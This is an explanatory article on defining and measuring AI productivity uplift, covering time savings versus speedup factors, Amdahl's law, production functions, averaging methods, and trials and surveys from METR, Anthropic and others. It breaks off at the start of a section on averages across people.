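# Defining AI uplift: time saved, output multipliers, added headcount and faster AI progress

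## What AI uplift means and the ideas needed to measure it

AI uplift is the productivity gain that people or organizations get from using artificial intelligence. Examples include a programmer fixing a bug in half the usual time or a company improving its models sooner than it would have without AI. People express uplift as a percentage of time saved, a speedup factor, a ratio of outputs, a number of added workers, or a multiplier on the pace at which AI itself improves. These are different quantities, so one can be large while another is small.

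In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published three figures on AI uplift that could all be true because they measure different things. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were merging about 8 times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Technical staff who answered a survey about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, put their productivity at roughly 4 times what it would be without AI. In that model's system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks), Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its overall progress in improving its models by a factor of less than 2.

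The differences have practical consequences because companies have written uplift into their safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties precautions to capability thresholds, one of which concerns AI that automates AI research. In the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said this threshold could be reached in two ways: its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automation. The company judges the acceleration against a doubling of the rate of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that, in the July 2026 version of the policy, the doubling is relative to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. A company could therefore multiply its code output many times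 and stay under the threshold.

Outside reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic about which thresholds it has passed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July 2026 models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. In November, METR's findings put the pace of progress at about twice the earlier rate. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, read this as a sign that Anthropic had passed the "dramatic acceleration" mark.

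Forecasts use the same numbers. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the survey figure meant what it seemed to mean. He wrote that if AI really were as useful as making every employee work four times faster at everything, his median forecast for AI that automates coding at an AI company would shorten from four years to about 1.3 years. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was further along than he had thought, and only a little from expecting faster progress afterwards.

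### From a task to the progress of AI

A gain from AI starts in a single task. It can then affect a person's working day, a team's output, the discovery of better methods and, eventually, the capability of models. Each level is measured with different quantities.

| Level | Quantities | What they compare |
|---|---|---|
| A task | Time saving, speedup factor | Time on the same task with and without AI |
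| A working day | Uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks, value uplift | A whole set of tasks, or the value of a day's work, with and without AI |
| A team or company | Output multiplier, headcount equivalent, serial and parallel labor multipliers | Counted output against a baseline period, or AI's help against faster or more numerous workers |
| Algorithmic progress | Rate of algorithmic progress | How fast methods improve, against a baseline rate |
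| AI progress as a whole | Overall progress multiplier | How fast capabilities improve, from better methods and more computing power together |

For one task, the time saving is the share of the original time that AI removes, and the speedup factor is the time without AI divided by the time with it. Measuring how much AI helps over a whole working day also requires the time share, which is the fraction of working time that this kind of task took before AI. For example, a tool that makes coding nearly instant saves less than an hour a week for someone who spent one hour a week writing code.

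People also change what they do once a task takes less time, so "the same day without AI" has more than one meaning. In a May 2026 note on definitions, METR distinguishes three measures. Uplift on old tasks is the speedup on the tasks a person did before AI was available. Uplift on new tasks is the speedup on the tasks the person chooses now. Value uplift compares the value of the work a person does in the same hours with and without AI, choosing tasks freely in both cases.

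A team's output depends on how its members' work fits together. As Anthropic's engineers began to produce more code, the company found that human review became a new bottleneck. This is an example of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, which says that when one part of a process gets faster, the parts that haven't sped up limit the overall speedup. Staff also came up with more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

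An output multiplier describes a team's gain by dividing counted output per person by the same count in a baseline period. The gain can also be described as the amount of human labor that would be worth as much as the AI. Redwood Research imagines a company that must give up AI, but in exchange everyone there would think, write, talk and do everything else some number of times faster. The serial labor multiplier is the speedup at which the company would be indifferent to this trade. The parallel labor multiplier is defined the same way, except that the company is offered more people instead of more speed, with the same mix of skills and knowledge as its present staff. A headcount equivalent states the trade as a number of added workers. Greenblatt considers a given multiple of people much less useful than the same multiple of speed. Cotra makes the similar point that ten people working together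 produce less than ten times what one of them would produce alone in the same hour.

Algorithmic progress means better methods, which let the same computing power yield a more capable model. Anthropic has sometimes called such improvements "compute multipliers", according to Cotra. A method with a multiplier of two gives a developer a result that would otherwise have taken twice the computing power in training. Researchers multiply the computing power used in training by all these improvements to get effective compute, a common measure of AI capability. Overall progress can therefore also come from buying more chips, without any improvement in methods.

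### Ratios, percentages and kinds of evidence

Some authors state uplift as a ratio and others as a percentage change. A ratio of 1 means no change, 1.5 means a 50 percent gain, and 2 means a 100 percent gain. The phrase "three times faster" is ambiguous because it can mean a ratio of 3 or, read strictly, a ratio of 4. Time saved is a percentage of the original time, so it cannot exceed 100 percent, while output can grow by any percentage.

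Most of the evidence for these numbers comes from randomized trials, surveys, output counts and benchmark trends, and each type best fits a different level of the chain.

In a randomized trial, researchers assign tasks by chance to be done with or without AI and compare the times. Chance assignment keeps the easy tasks from ending up mostly in one group, which makes the trial the cleanest test of cause and effect for single tasks. Trials also show how unreliable people's impressions can be. In METR's trial with experienced open-source developers in early 2025, participants believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had slowed them down by about as much. That result applies to the tools available then, and the experiment has become hard to repeat. METR (2026) reported that some developers declined to take part and others ran several AI agents at once, which makes it hard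 to measure how long any one task takes. If the people who gain most from AI are also the most likely to refuse to work without it, a trial will understate the average gain.

A survey is cheaper and can cover models that nobody outside the company has used, but its answers depend on how respondents understand the question. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey in it was little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample, the coarse questions, their framing, and earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower than its staff reported in the March 2026 poll, partly because many may not have thought through the subtleties of the definition. Redwood Research would rather hear from employees who understand exactly which kind of uplift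 the question is about, even if they are not a representative sample. That seems sensible when the definition can change the answer more than the choice of respondents can.

A company can use its own records to count the lines of code merged or products released per person each quarter, without relying on anyone's judgment. But lines of code vary in value, and Anthropic says its own count almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

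The usual evidence of overall AI progress is a trend in scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. A single benchmark stops being informative once models score near the top, so Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a statistical method called item response theory to estimate the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, much as examiners do when different pupils take different exams. Anthropic built an internal version from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. To measure the change in pace, the company plots its best models' scores against time, fits one straight line to the earlier period and another to the later one, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

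With so few models at the frontier, that ratio is unstable. For Claude Mythos Preview it ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the analysts placed the break between the two periods. A steeper slope also doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and attributed the change in slope to human research, not AI assistance. It also pointed out that the slope leading up to a model reflects help from earlier models and cannot show what the new one will contribute. In the November review, outsiders had to rely heavily on this kind of trend because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

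*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking several measures together, since no single one follows automation or its effects perfectly. The measures include how researchers divide their time, how many researchers a company employs and what it uses its computing power for. Trials and surveys leave open how a gain in one activity carries over to the whole, and records of this kind would help answer that.

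### Production functions

Economists handle that problem with a production function, a formula that gives the amount of output for any amounts of the inputs. The simplest one in common use is the Cobb-Douglas function. For output Y and two inputs, X₁ and X₂, it reads:

Y = A × X₁^a × X₂^(1 − a)

The constant A sets the scale. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the first input, so raising X₁ by 1 percent raises output by about a × 1 percent. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles output. METR uses a function of this type to illustrate value uplift. It takes the value of an engineer's day as the square root of the product of documents written and code changes made, so both exponents are one half.

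Cobb-Douglas builds in a fixed assumption about how easily one input can stand in for the other. The constant elasticity of substitution function, or CES, leaves this open:

Y = A × [a × X₁^r + (1 − a) × X₂^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing producer shifts the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, like gas and electricity for heating a house, and complements when it is below 1, like bicycle frames and wheels. When inputs are complements, the scarcer one limits total output. As σ approaches 1, the CES formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

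Suppose both inputs have equal weight and start at 1 unit each, so output is also 1. One input then rises to 9 units while the other stays at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Relation between the inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Perfect substitutes | 5 |
| 2 | Substitutes | 4 |
| 1 | Cobb-Douglas | 3 |
| 0.5 | Complements | 1.8 |
| 0 | Perfect complements | 1 |

Depending on σ, the same ninefold increase can multiply output by five or leave it unchanged, and the gap widens for larger increases. With σ at 0.5, output in this example stays below 2 however much the first input grows, because the unchanged input limits it. Under Cobb-Douglas, output has no upper limit, but raising it tenfold takes a hundred times as much of the first input.

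### Labor and computing power in AI research

The two main inputs to research on AI methods are researchers' labor and the computing power for their experiments. Chan and colleagues divide the work into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. AI that writes code faster shortens the design stage considerably, but it does not by itself supply the chips needed to run the experiments. An idea that works on a small model may also fail on a large one, so promising ideas need to be tested at scale. Anthropic cites this need as one reason why a productivity gain on individual tasks does not produce an equal gain in research progress.

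Experiment compute is an input to algorithmic progress, because more of it helps researchers find better methods. Training compute, the computing power that trains the finished model, enters one level later, where it combines with those methods to produce a more capable system.

Redwood Research and Cotra both model algorithmic progress as a Cobb-Douglas function of labor and experiment compute, with similar weight on each. Greenblatt thinks this form holds reasonably well as long as neither input grows more than about thirtyfold, and is less sure beyond that. If labor and compute are instead strong complements, researchers who work many times faster will soon be waiting for their experiments to finish, and further speed will help little. Chan and colleagues list such compute bottlenecks among the factors that could dampen an acceleration, and say there is limited evidence so far for a self-reinforcing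 loop of AI improving AI.

σ is easy to confuse with a second elasticity, "the elasticity of progress to researcher output", which Anthropic used to estimate its overall progress multiplier. This second elasticity is the percentage by which progress speeds up when researchers' output rises by 1 percent. For algorithmic progress under Cobb-Douglas, it equals the exponent on labor and stays the same however large the uplift becomes. Under CES with σ below 1, it shrinks as labor grows relative to compute, so an elasticity that fits a small uplift will overstate the effect of a large one.

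## Percentage time saved and the speedup factor

The time saving and the speedup factor describe the same change in a single task, so either one gives the other. If the task takes time T₀ without AI and T₁ with it, the time saving s is:

s = (T₀ − T₁) / T₀ = 1 − T₁/T₀

It follows that T₁/T₀ = 1 − s. The speedup factor g is that fraction turned upside down:

g = T₀/T₁ = 1 / (1 − s)

A speedup factor of g corresponds to a time saving of s = 1 − 1/g. If a task used to take an hour and now takes 12 minutes, the time saving is 80 percent and the speedup factor is 5.

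| Time saving | Minutes left of an hour | Speedup factor | Factor if the true saving is five points lower or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48 | 1.25 | 1.18 or 1.33 |
| 50% | 30 | 2 | 1.8 or 2.2 |
| 67% | 20 | 3 | 2.6 or 3.6 |
| 80% | 12 | 5 | 4 or 6.7 |
| 90% | 6 | 10 | 6.7 or 20 |

The speedup factor rises steeply towards the bottom of the table, so large factors are sensitive to small errors in the time saved. As a rule of thumb, an error of one percentage point in the saving shifts the factor g by about g percent, which is little more than 1 percent at a saving of 20 percent and about 10 percent at a saving of 90 percent. Someone who remembers saving 20 percent when the truth was 25 reports a factor of 1.25 instead of 1.33, but the same five-point error between 90 and 95 percent is the difference between a factor of 10 and a factor of 20. For example, if an AI agent cuts an hour's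 task to three minutes and the user forgets to count another three minutes spent checking the result, the reported factor is 20 and the real one is 10.

An exploratory analysis by METR (2026) covered 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, a coding agent, that seven of METR's technical staff generated in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the analyst compared these estimates with the time people actually spent. The resulting speedup factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13, which correspond to time savings of 33 and 92 percent. At the upper end of this range, the factor rises steeply with each additional percentage point saved. The analyst treated the factors as a soft upper bound on the true uplift.

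As the speedup factor rises, further increases save less time. Doubling the speed of an hour-long task saves 30 minutes, doubling it again saves 15 more, and going from a factor of 10 to a factor of 20 saves 3. People also misjudge how much time driving faster saves. Respondents preferred a road improvement that raised the average speed from 70 to 110 km/h over one that raised it from 30 to 40 km/h, although the first saves about 31 minutes per 100 kilometers and the second about 50.

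### How half the time could become "three times as fast"

Saving 50 percent of the time on a task doubles the rate of work, and a threefold speedup requires saving two thirds of it. It is still easy to mistake a 50 percent saving for a threefold speedup. No published example of exactly this mistake seems to exist, so the two explanations below describe how someone might make it.

Confusing "percent of" with "percent more" can inflate a reported speedup. When a task takes half the time, the new rate is 200 percent of the old rate, or 100 percent more. If somebody reports this as "200 percent more", the next person may add 200 to the original 100 and get three times the old rate. The Chicago Manual of Style's *Usage and Grammar* warns about the same confusion with prices, where 300 percent of a cost is three times the cost and 300 percent more is four times. It advises writers to avoid both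 expressions because many people don't know the difference.

Experiments support them on that last point. *The Off by 100% Bias* (Fisher and Mormann, 2022) reports six main studies with 2,395 participants, using claims such as a vacuum cleaner with a "125% longer runtime". Many consumers took this to mean 125 percent of the old runtime, which is only 25 percent longer. People who were good with numbers also showed the bias, according to SMU's *Consumer Marketing Math* (2022), a summary from the authors' university. These consumers read "more than" as "of" and underestimated the change, whereas the threefold error comes from reading "of" as "more than". The studies show that people mix up the two phrases, but not how often they do so in the direction that inflates a speedup.

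The other route is to count one gain twice. Suppose AI lets a programmer finish a day's work by noon and do a second day's work in the afternoon. The programmer has produced two days' work in one day, so output has doubled. A manager might get three by counting the programmer as twice as fast and then adding the extra day's work done in the time saved, but the doubling already includes that work. A variant of the error converts the 50 percent time saving into a factor of 1.5 and multiplies it by 2 for the doubled output, which again gives 3.

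### Percentages that sound alike

Most confusion about percentages comes from not knowing whether a figure refers to time or speed. The table shows what four common phrases mean for a task that used to take an hour.

| Phrase | Speedup factor | Time saving | Minutes left of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent less time | 2 | 50% | 30 |
| 50 percent faster, read as a change in speed | 1.5 | 33% | 40 |
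| 50 percent faster, used to mean 50 percent less time | 2 | 50% | 30 |
| 50 percent more output in the same time | 1.5 | 33% | 40 |
| 100 percent uplift | 2 | 50% | 30 |

"Faster" needs two rows because authors use it both ways. In computer architecture, "X is N times faster than Y" means, by settled convention, that Y's execution time divided by X's is N. Lecture slides from the University of Washington use this definition. Percentages are easier to misread, even in that field. In slides for another architecture course, Dean Tullsen lists "speedup of 1.6", "1.6 times as fast" and "60% speedup" as equivalent, and notes that the last is correct but often misinterpreted.

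An early trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as a programmer types, shows how a published "percent faster" can come about. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Chance decided who got Copilot. The clock ran until a programmer's code passed all 12 automatic tests, and quicker programmers earned more. In each group 35 people finished. Those with Copilot took 71.17 minutes on average and the others took 160.89, so the calculation was:

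(160.89 − 71.17) / 160.89 = 55.8 percent

Peng and colleagues reported that the Copilot group was "55.8% faster". This figure is the percentage of time saved, and the matching speedup factor is 160.89 / 71.17, or 2.26. Later in the paper, they called the result a "55.8% increase in productivity" and considered what such an increase would mean for the whole economy. This conversion error understates their finding, because a speedup factor of 2.26 is a 126 percent increase in productivity on this task. Their 95 percent confidence interval ran from 21 to 89 percent less time, which converts to a speedup factor between 1.3 and 9.

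Peng and colleagues' participants guessed that Copilot would raise, or had raised, their productivity by 35 percent. Peng and colleagues called this an underestimate compared with the 55.8 percent time saving they measured. The comparison holds only if participants meant time saved. If they meant output per hour, their guess corresponds to a factor of 1.35, which is much further below the measured 2.26 than 35 percent is below 55.8 percent.

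Surveys can avoid some of this by spelling out the unit. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, employees choose among answers such as "I get 40-60% more done in the same time", which is clearly a percentage of output and corresponds to a time saving of 29 to 38 percent. However, the highest answer is "more than 100 percent", so everyone who saves more than half their time gives the same answer, whether their speedup factor is 2.1 or 10.

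A summary of Anthropic's staff research reports a 50 percent productivity boost and, in the same sentence, a "2-3x increase" on the year before. The multiple describes growth in the boost, but it is easy to misread as staff working two to three times as fast. If the boost was 50 percent after growing two- to threefold, it had been about 17 to 25 percent a year earlier, so the productivity factor went from roughly 1.2 to 1.5.

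METR's publications use more than one unit. The transcript analysis gives factors, but METR's May 2026 note on definitions gives a percentage. In the note, work that falls from eight hours to six has an uplift of +33 percent, although the worker saves 25 percent of the time. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know the unit to interpret them.

People probably can't make these conversions reliably in their heads. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about the value of their work with AI. It asked how long they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked for a fraction of the value, in a question designed so that the answer would be roughly the reciprocal of the first. Someone who would have needed two months, for example, should have answered one half. The two sets of answers differed clearly, which surprised METR. Respondents may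 have understood the questions differently or found one direction harder to imagine than the other.

Converting between time and output also requires that a person does one task at a time. The University of Washington slides illustrate this with two aircraft flying from Washington to Paris. Concorde took 3 hours and a Boeing 747 took 6.5, but the 747 carried 470 passengers to Concorde's 132, so it moved about 60 percent more passenger-miles per hour. Similarly, a developer who runs several AI agents at once can finish more tasks per day even if each task takes as long as before, or longer, so the time saved per task is a poor measure of the change in output.

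### Why slowdowns look different from speedups

The formula also works when AI makes a task take longer, in which case the time saving is negative. If a task takes 19 percent longer, s is −0.19 and g is 1/1.19, or 0.84. Subtracting 19 percent from 1 would give 0.81, which is close enough for the error to go unnoticed. The error is much greater for larger slowdowns. If a task takes 100 percent longer, g is 0.5, but subtraction would give zero.

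The two directions differ because a percentage change depends on its starting point. In an example from a Macmillan statistics textbook, a student scores 5 points on one quiz, 10 on the next and 5 on the third. The score rises by 100 percent and then falls by 50 percent, although it ends where it began. A decrease also cannot exceed 100 percent. This limits how much time a speedup can save, but when the change is measured in speed, the limit applies to slowdowns instead, because a speedup factor can grow indefinitely but cannot drop below zero.

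If a task takes half as long, time falls by 50 percent and speed rises by 100 percent. If it takes twice as long, time rises by 100 percent and speed falls by 50 percent. Halving and doubling the time therefore look unequal as percentage changes in either time or speed. In logarithms of the ratio of new time to old, they are equal in size and opposite in sign, which is one reason researchers often estimate effects in logarithms.

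### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known measured slowdown comes from a METR trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The trial recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large, mature open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour and offered no bonuses for finished tasks, because bonuses could have tempted them to split up their work or lower their standards.

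The developers listed real bugs to fix and features to add, in pieces of about two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all tasks, a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. Because the developers had already defined the tasks, AI could not change what counted as a task, as it could in earlier studies that counted lines of code or proposed code changes. The Copilot trial also had a fixed task, writing a basic web server, but Becker and colleagues considered it unrepresentative of most software work and probably similar to much of the model's training data.

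The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they could use AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI. They recorded their screens and reported their own working time, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for.

Becker and colleagues reported the percentage change in time, which is the percentage time saved with its sign reversed. The last column of the table gives their averages as speedup factors.

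| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 1.64 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2 to 39 percent more time, or a speedup factor between 0.98 and 0.72. The change in time that developers remembered differed from the measured change by 39 percentage points, and the speedup factor they remembered was about one and a half times the measured one.

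Units changed several times within this one study. Developers forecast two durations. In the exit survey they gave a factor, entering 2 if AI had made them twice as fast and 0.5 if it had made them half as fast, so the remembered saving of 20 percent was converted from that factor. The experts also forecast a factor, and their instructions described a halving of the time as a "100% speedup". In the paper, Becker and colleagues would report the same halving as a change of −50 percent and loosely call it a 50 percent speedup. They acknowledge in a footnote that this is a mild abuse of language, because speedup refers to a rate and they measured time. In its 2026 survey, METR put the perceived uplift in the trial at about 32 percent, which matches the developers' forecast of 24 percent less time, expressed as a gain in speed.

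The slowdown persisted across a range of checks. The 19 percent figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for how long developers expected each task to take. Without that adjustment, the tasks with AI took 34 percent longer, partly because they happened to be slightly harder. On the same set of tasks, screen recordings and reported times gave nearly the same slowdown, one 25 percent and the other 24 percent.

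The developers misjudged the average effect of the AI tools, but their forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated well with the actual times, at about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect correlation. AI also did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected the largest savings. Becker and colleagues found evidence that several features of the setting contributed to the slowdown, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects and the unreliability of the AI, whose suggestions developers accepted less than 44 percent of the time.

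These results apply to the tools of early 2025, and most of the work took place in February and March. Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable systems could speed up developers even in this setting, and they thought their results were compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) reported a "speedup of -18%" for developers who had also taken part in the first trial. This means that tasks took 18 percent less time, although the minus sign could suggest a slowdown. The speedup factor is 1.22, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.61. For newly recruited developers, it is 1.04. METR thinks both figures are probably too low and is changing the trial's design, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

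## Averaging speedups across tasks and people

Suppose a programmer spends an hour writing code and an hour reviewing colleagues' code. AI makes the writing ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the reviewing, so the speedup factors are 10 and 1. There are three common ways to average them.

| Mean | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | (10 + 1) / 2 | 5.5 |
| Geometric | √(10 × 1) | 3.16 |
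| Harmonic | 2 / (1/10 + 1/1) | 1.82 |

Only the harmonic mean gives the correct overall speedup. The two tasks took 2 hours before AI. Now the writing takes 6 minutes and the reviewing still takes an hour, so the total is 1.1 hours and the speedup is 2 / 1.1, or 1.82. If the speedup were 5.5, the arithmetic mean, the programmer would finish both tasks in about 22 minutes, but the reviewing alone takes 60. The arithmetic mean is wrong here because it adds the speeds of the tasks instead of the time they take.

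### Time shares and Amdahl's law

The same reasoning works for any number of tasks. Let T be the total time before AI, w₁, w₂ and so on the time shares of the tasks, and g₁, g₂ and so on their speedup factors. A task that took w₁ × T before AI takes w₁ × T / g₁ with it. Adding up the new times and dividing T by the sum gives the speedup factor G for the whole set, which is the uplift on old tasks:

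G = 1 / (w₁/g₁ + w₂/g₂ + ...)

This is a harmonic mean that weights each task by its share of the time before AI. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, derives it for computer programs whose sections speed up by different amounts, and shows that Amdahl's law is a special case. In Amdahl's version, one part of the work, with time share p, becomes s times as fast and the rest stays as it was:

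G = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, which speed up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time. *High Performance Computing for Geospatial Applications* (2019) notes that he had a stake in the argument because he helped design large single-processor machines for IBM. The formula is simple arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on his motives.

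As s grows, p/s approaches zero and G approaches 1 / (1 − p). If AI does not speed up half of a job, the whole job can therefore be at most twice as fast.

| Share of the job that AI leaves untouched | Speedup of the job if the rest is 10 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.08 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.26 | 10 |

Near the ceiling, speeding up the same part of the work even more saves little time. If the programmer's AI wrote code 100 times as fast instead of 10 times, it would save another 5.4 minutes, while making the reviewing 1.5 times as fast would save 20 minutes.

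When OpenAI announced GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, it said that frontier models could complete them roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that this counts only the model's time. An expert takes 404 minutes per task on average. GPT-5 drafts an answer in about 4.5 minutes, but an expert then needs 109 minutes to review it. Even if every draft were good enough to use, the speedup would be 404 / (4.5 + 109), or about 3.6. GDPval's own paper, which assumes that experts redo the failed tasks, reports speedups of 1.12 to 1.39. Even a newer model that drafted answers instantly could not raise the speedup above about 3.7 unless the review took less time.

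The time shares in these formulas have to come from before AI. If the programmer kept a time log only after getting the AI tool, it would show 9.1 percent of the time on writing and 90.9 percent on reviewing. Put into Amdahl's formula, these shares give a speedup of 1.09, which hides most of the gain. They do work in an arithmetic mean:

0.091 × 10 + 0.909 × 1 = 1.82

The two methods agree as long as the tasks stay the same. A task's share of the time after AI is its new time divided by the new total, or (w/g) × G. Multiplying by g gives w × G, and because the old shares w add up to 1, these products sum to G. An arithmetic mean of speedups is therefore correct if it weights each task by the time people spend on it with AI. If the programmer has since taken on extra work, the arithmetic mean instead gives the uplift on the new set of tasks.

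Amdahl's formula also assumes that tasks are done one after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) uses it to show that if an AI tool makes a fifth of a hardware project 20 times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.235 times faster. The paper adds that real workflows are not serial. Suppose a feature needs three days of coding and a five-day security check that runs at the same time. Instant coding would save three days of labor, but the feature would still ship on the same date.

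### Averaging first or converting first

Averaging time savings before converting them into a speedup gives a different answer from converting them first. The programmer saves 90 percent of the time on writing and nothing on reviewing, an average of 45 percent. The correct speedup is therefore 1 / (1 − 0.45), or 1.82. Converting first gives speedups of 10 and 1, which average 5.5.

This is because 1/g equals 1 − s for each task, so the weighted sum in the formula for G is 1 minus the weighted average saving. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how much AI agents can speed up existing programs, states the general result that the weighted harmonic mean of the speedups equals 1 / (1 − average saving), as long as both averages use the same weights.

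The gap is also large for less extreme numbers. Take three tasks of equal length with savings of 20, 50 and 80 percent. The average saving is 50 percent, so the work as a whole is twice as fast. The three speedup factors are 1.25, 2 and 5, and their arithmetic mean is 2.75, which would require a saving of 64 percent. Converting savings to speedup factors before averaging gives a higher figure unless all the savings are equal, because the speedup factor rises more steeply as the time saved increases.

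The choice of average can change which model ranks first. On *Accelerate Bench*, Hy4-Preview had the highest geometric mean speedup, at 2.13, but GPT-6 Astra came first on the benchmark's main score, which ranks models in the same order as the harmonic mean.

### What a geometric mean measures

The geometric mean of n speedup factors is the nth root of their product. Averaging the logarithms of the factors and converting back gives the same number. Doubling the speed of any task raises this mean by the same factor, however long the task is.

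Nematallah recommends the geometric mean when relative changes matter and a task's length is unrelated to its importance. SPEC, a standard set of programs for comparing computers, is an example. One program in the set takes 503 seconds on a particular machine and another takes 113, but that doesn't make the first 4.5 times as important. The geometric mean describes a typical proportional change, not the change in total hours. In an example from *GSO* (2025), a benchmark of software optimization, speedup factors of 0.1 and 1,000 have a geometric mean of 10. If each task used to take an hour, the two now take slightly more than 10 hours together, about five times as long as before. *GSO* uses the harmonic mean instead because slowdowns lower it sharply and very large speedups barely affect it.

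Economists use geometric means for a different reason. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function, the geometric mean of the speedups, weighted by each task's share of time before AI, is the value uplift for someone who divides their time optimally. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) estimated Claude's effect on the whole economy this way. In METR's account of the calculation, people regularly used Claude for about 11 percent of tasks, weighted by wages, and it cut the time for those tasks by 80 percent, a speedup factor of 5. The average of the logarithms is 0.11 × ln 5, which gives a productivity gain of roughly 17 percent.

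If everyone instead went on doing the same work in the same proportions, the harmonic formula would give a gain of 1 / (0.89 + 0.11/5) − 1, or about 10 percent. The difference comes entirely from the assumption about how easily one kind of work can replace another. Anthropic warned that tasks where AI helps less might become bottlenecks to growth, which would bring the gain closer to the lower figure.

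### Why trials work with logarithms

Task times are usually skewed, with many short tasks and a few very long ones. In a small trial, two or three long tasks that land in the AI group can determine the difference between the average times. Taking logarithms of the times reduces the influence of those tasks, and it suits trials where researchers expect AI to change a task's time roughly in proportion to its length.

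METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers is an example. Becker and colleagues fitted this equation to the completion times:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The coefficient β is the average difference in log time between tasks with and without AI, adjusted for the forecasts. Including the forecasts makes the estimate of β more precise because they account for much of the variation in difficulty. Exponentiating β gives a ratio of geometric means, which was 1.19 in this trial, the reported slowdown of 19 percent.

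The developers did each task only once, with or without AI, so nobody can calculate a speedup ratio for any single task. Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks comparable on average, which is enough to estimate the average effect but not to determine what share of tasks AI helped on. Lijo calculated from the published data that this share could be as low as 3 percent or as high as 82 percent.

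Becker and colleagues set out to measure the ratio of average times, which a manager can use to work out how many hours the tool adds or saves. Their equation gives this ratio if the unexplained variation doesn't depend on whether AI was allowed or on how long the developer expected the task to take. The geometric figure can misstate total time when the proportional effect varies with the length of the task, or when AI makes completion times more variable.

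Task length can change whether AI appears to save time. If nine one-hour tasks take 20 percent longer with AI and one 20-hour task takes half as long, the geometric mean of the time ratios is 1.10, an average slowdown of about 10 percent. But total time falls from 29 hours to 20.8, a saving of 28 percent. Both numbers are right, but someone deciding whether to buy the tool would probably care more about the total hours.

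More erratic times seem to matter in METR's data. Lijo re-analyzed the 246 tasks with a method that fits average times directly, and found that AI added 24 percent to total time instead of 19. He saw little evidence that the length of the tasks explained the gap, but the times with AI were more spread out. Their logarithms had a standard deviation of 0.66 after allowing for the forecasts, against 0.60 without AI. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the ratio of average times is the geometric ratio multiplied by a correction for the spread:

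1.188 × e^((0.66² − 0.60²) / 2) = 1.23

That is close to his direct estimate. In METR's follow-up trial, the two methods differ in the other direction. For returning developers, the direct method gives 25 percent less time, a speedup factor of 1.33, compared with METR's reported 18 percent. Lijo drew no further conclusion because there were only nine returning developers and many tasks were missing because people would not do them without AI. For the 2025 trial, his 95 percent interval for the added time runs from 0.4 to 53 percent, so the choice of average adds much less uncertainty than the sample size.

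### Averages across people

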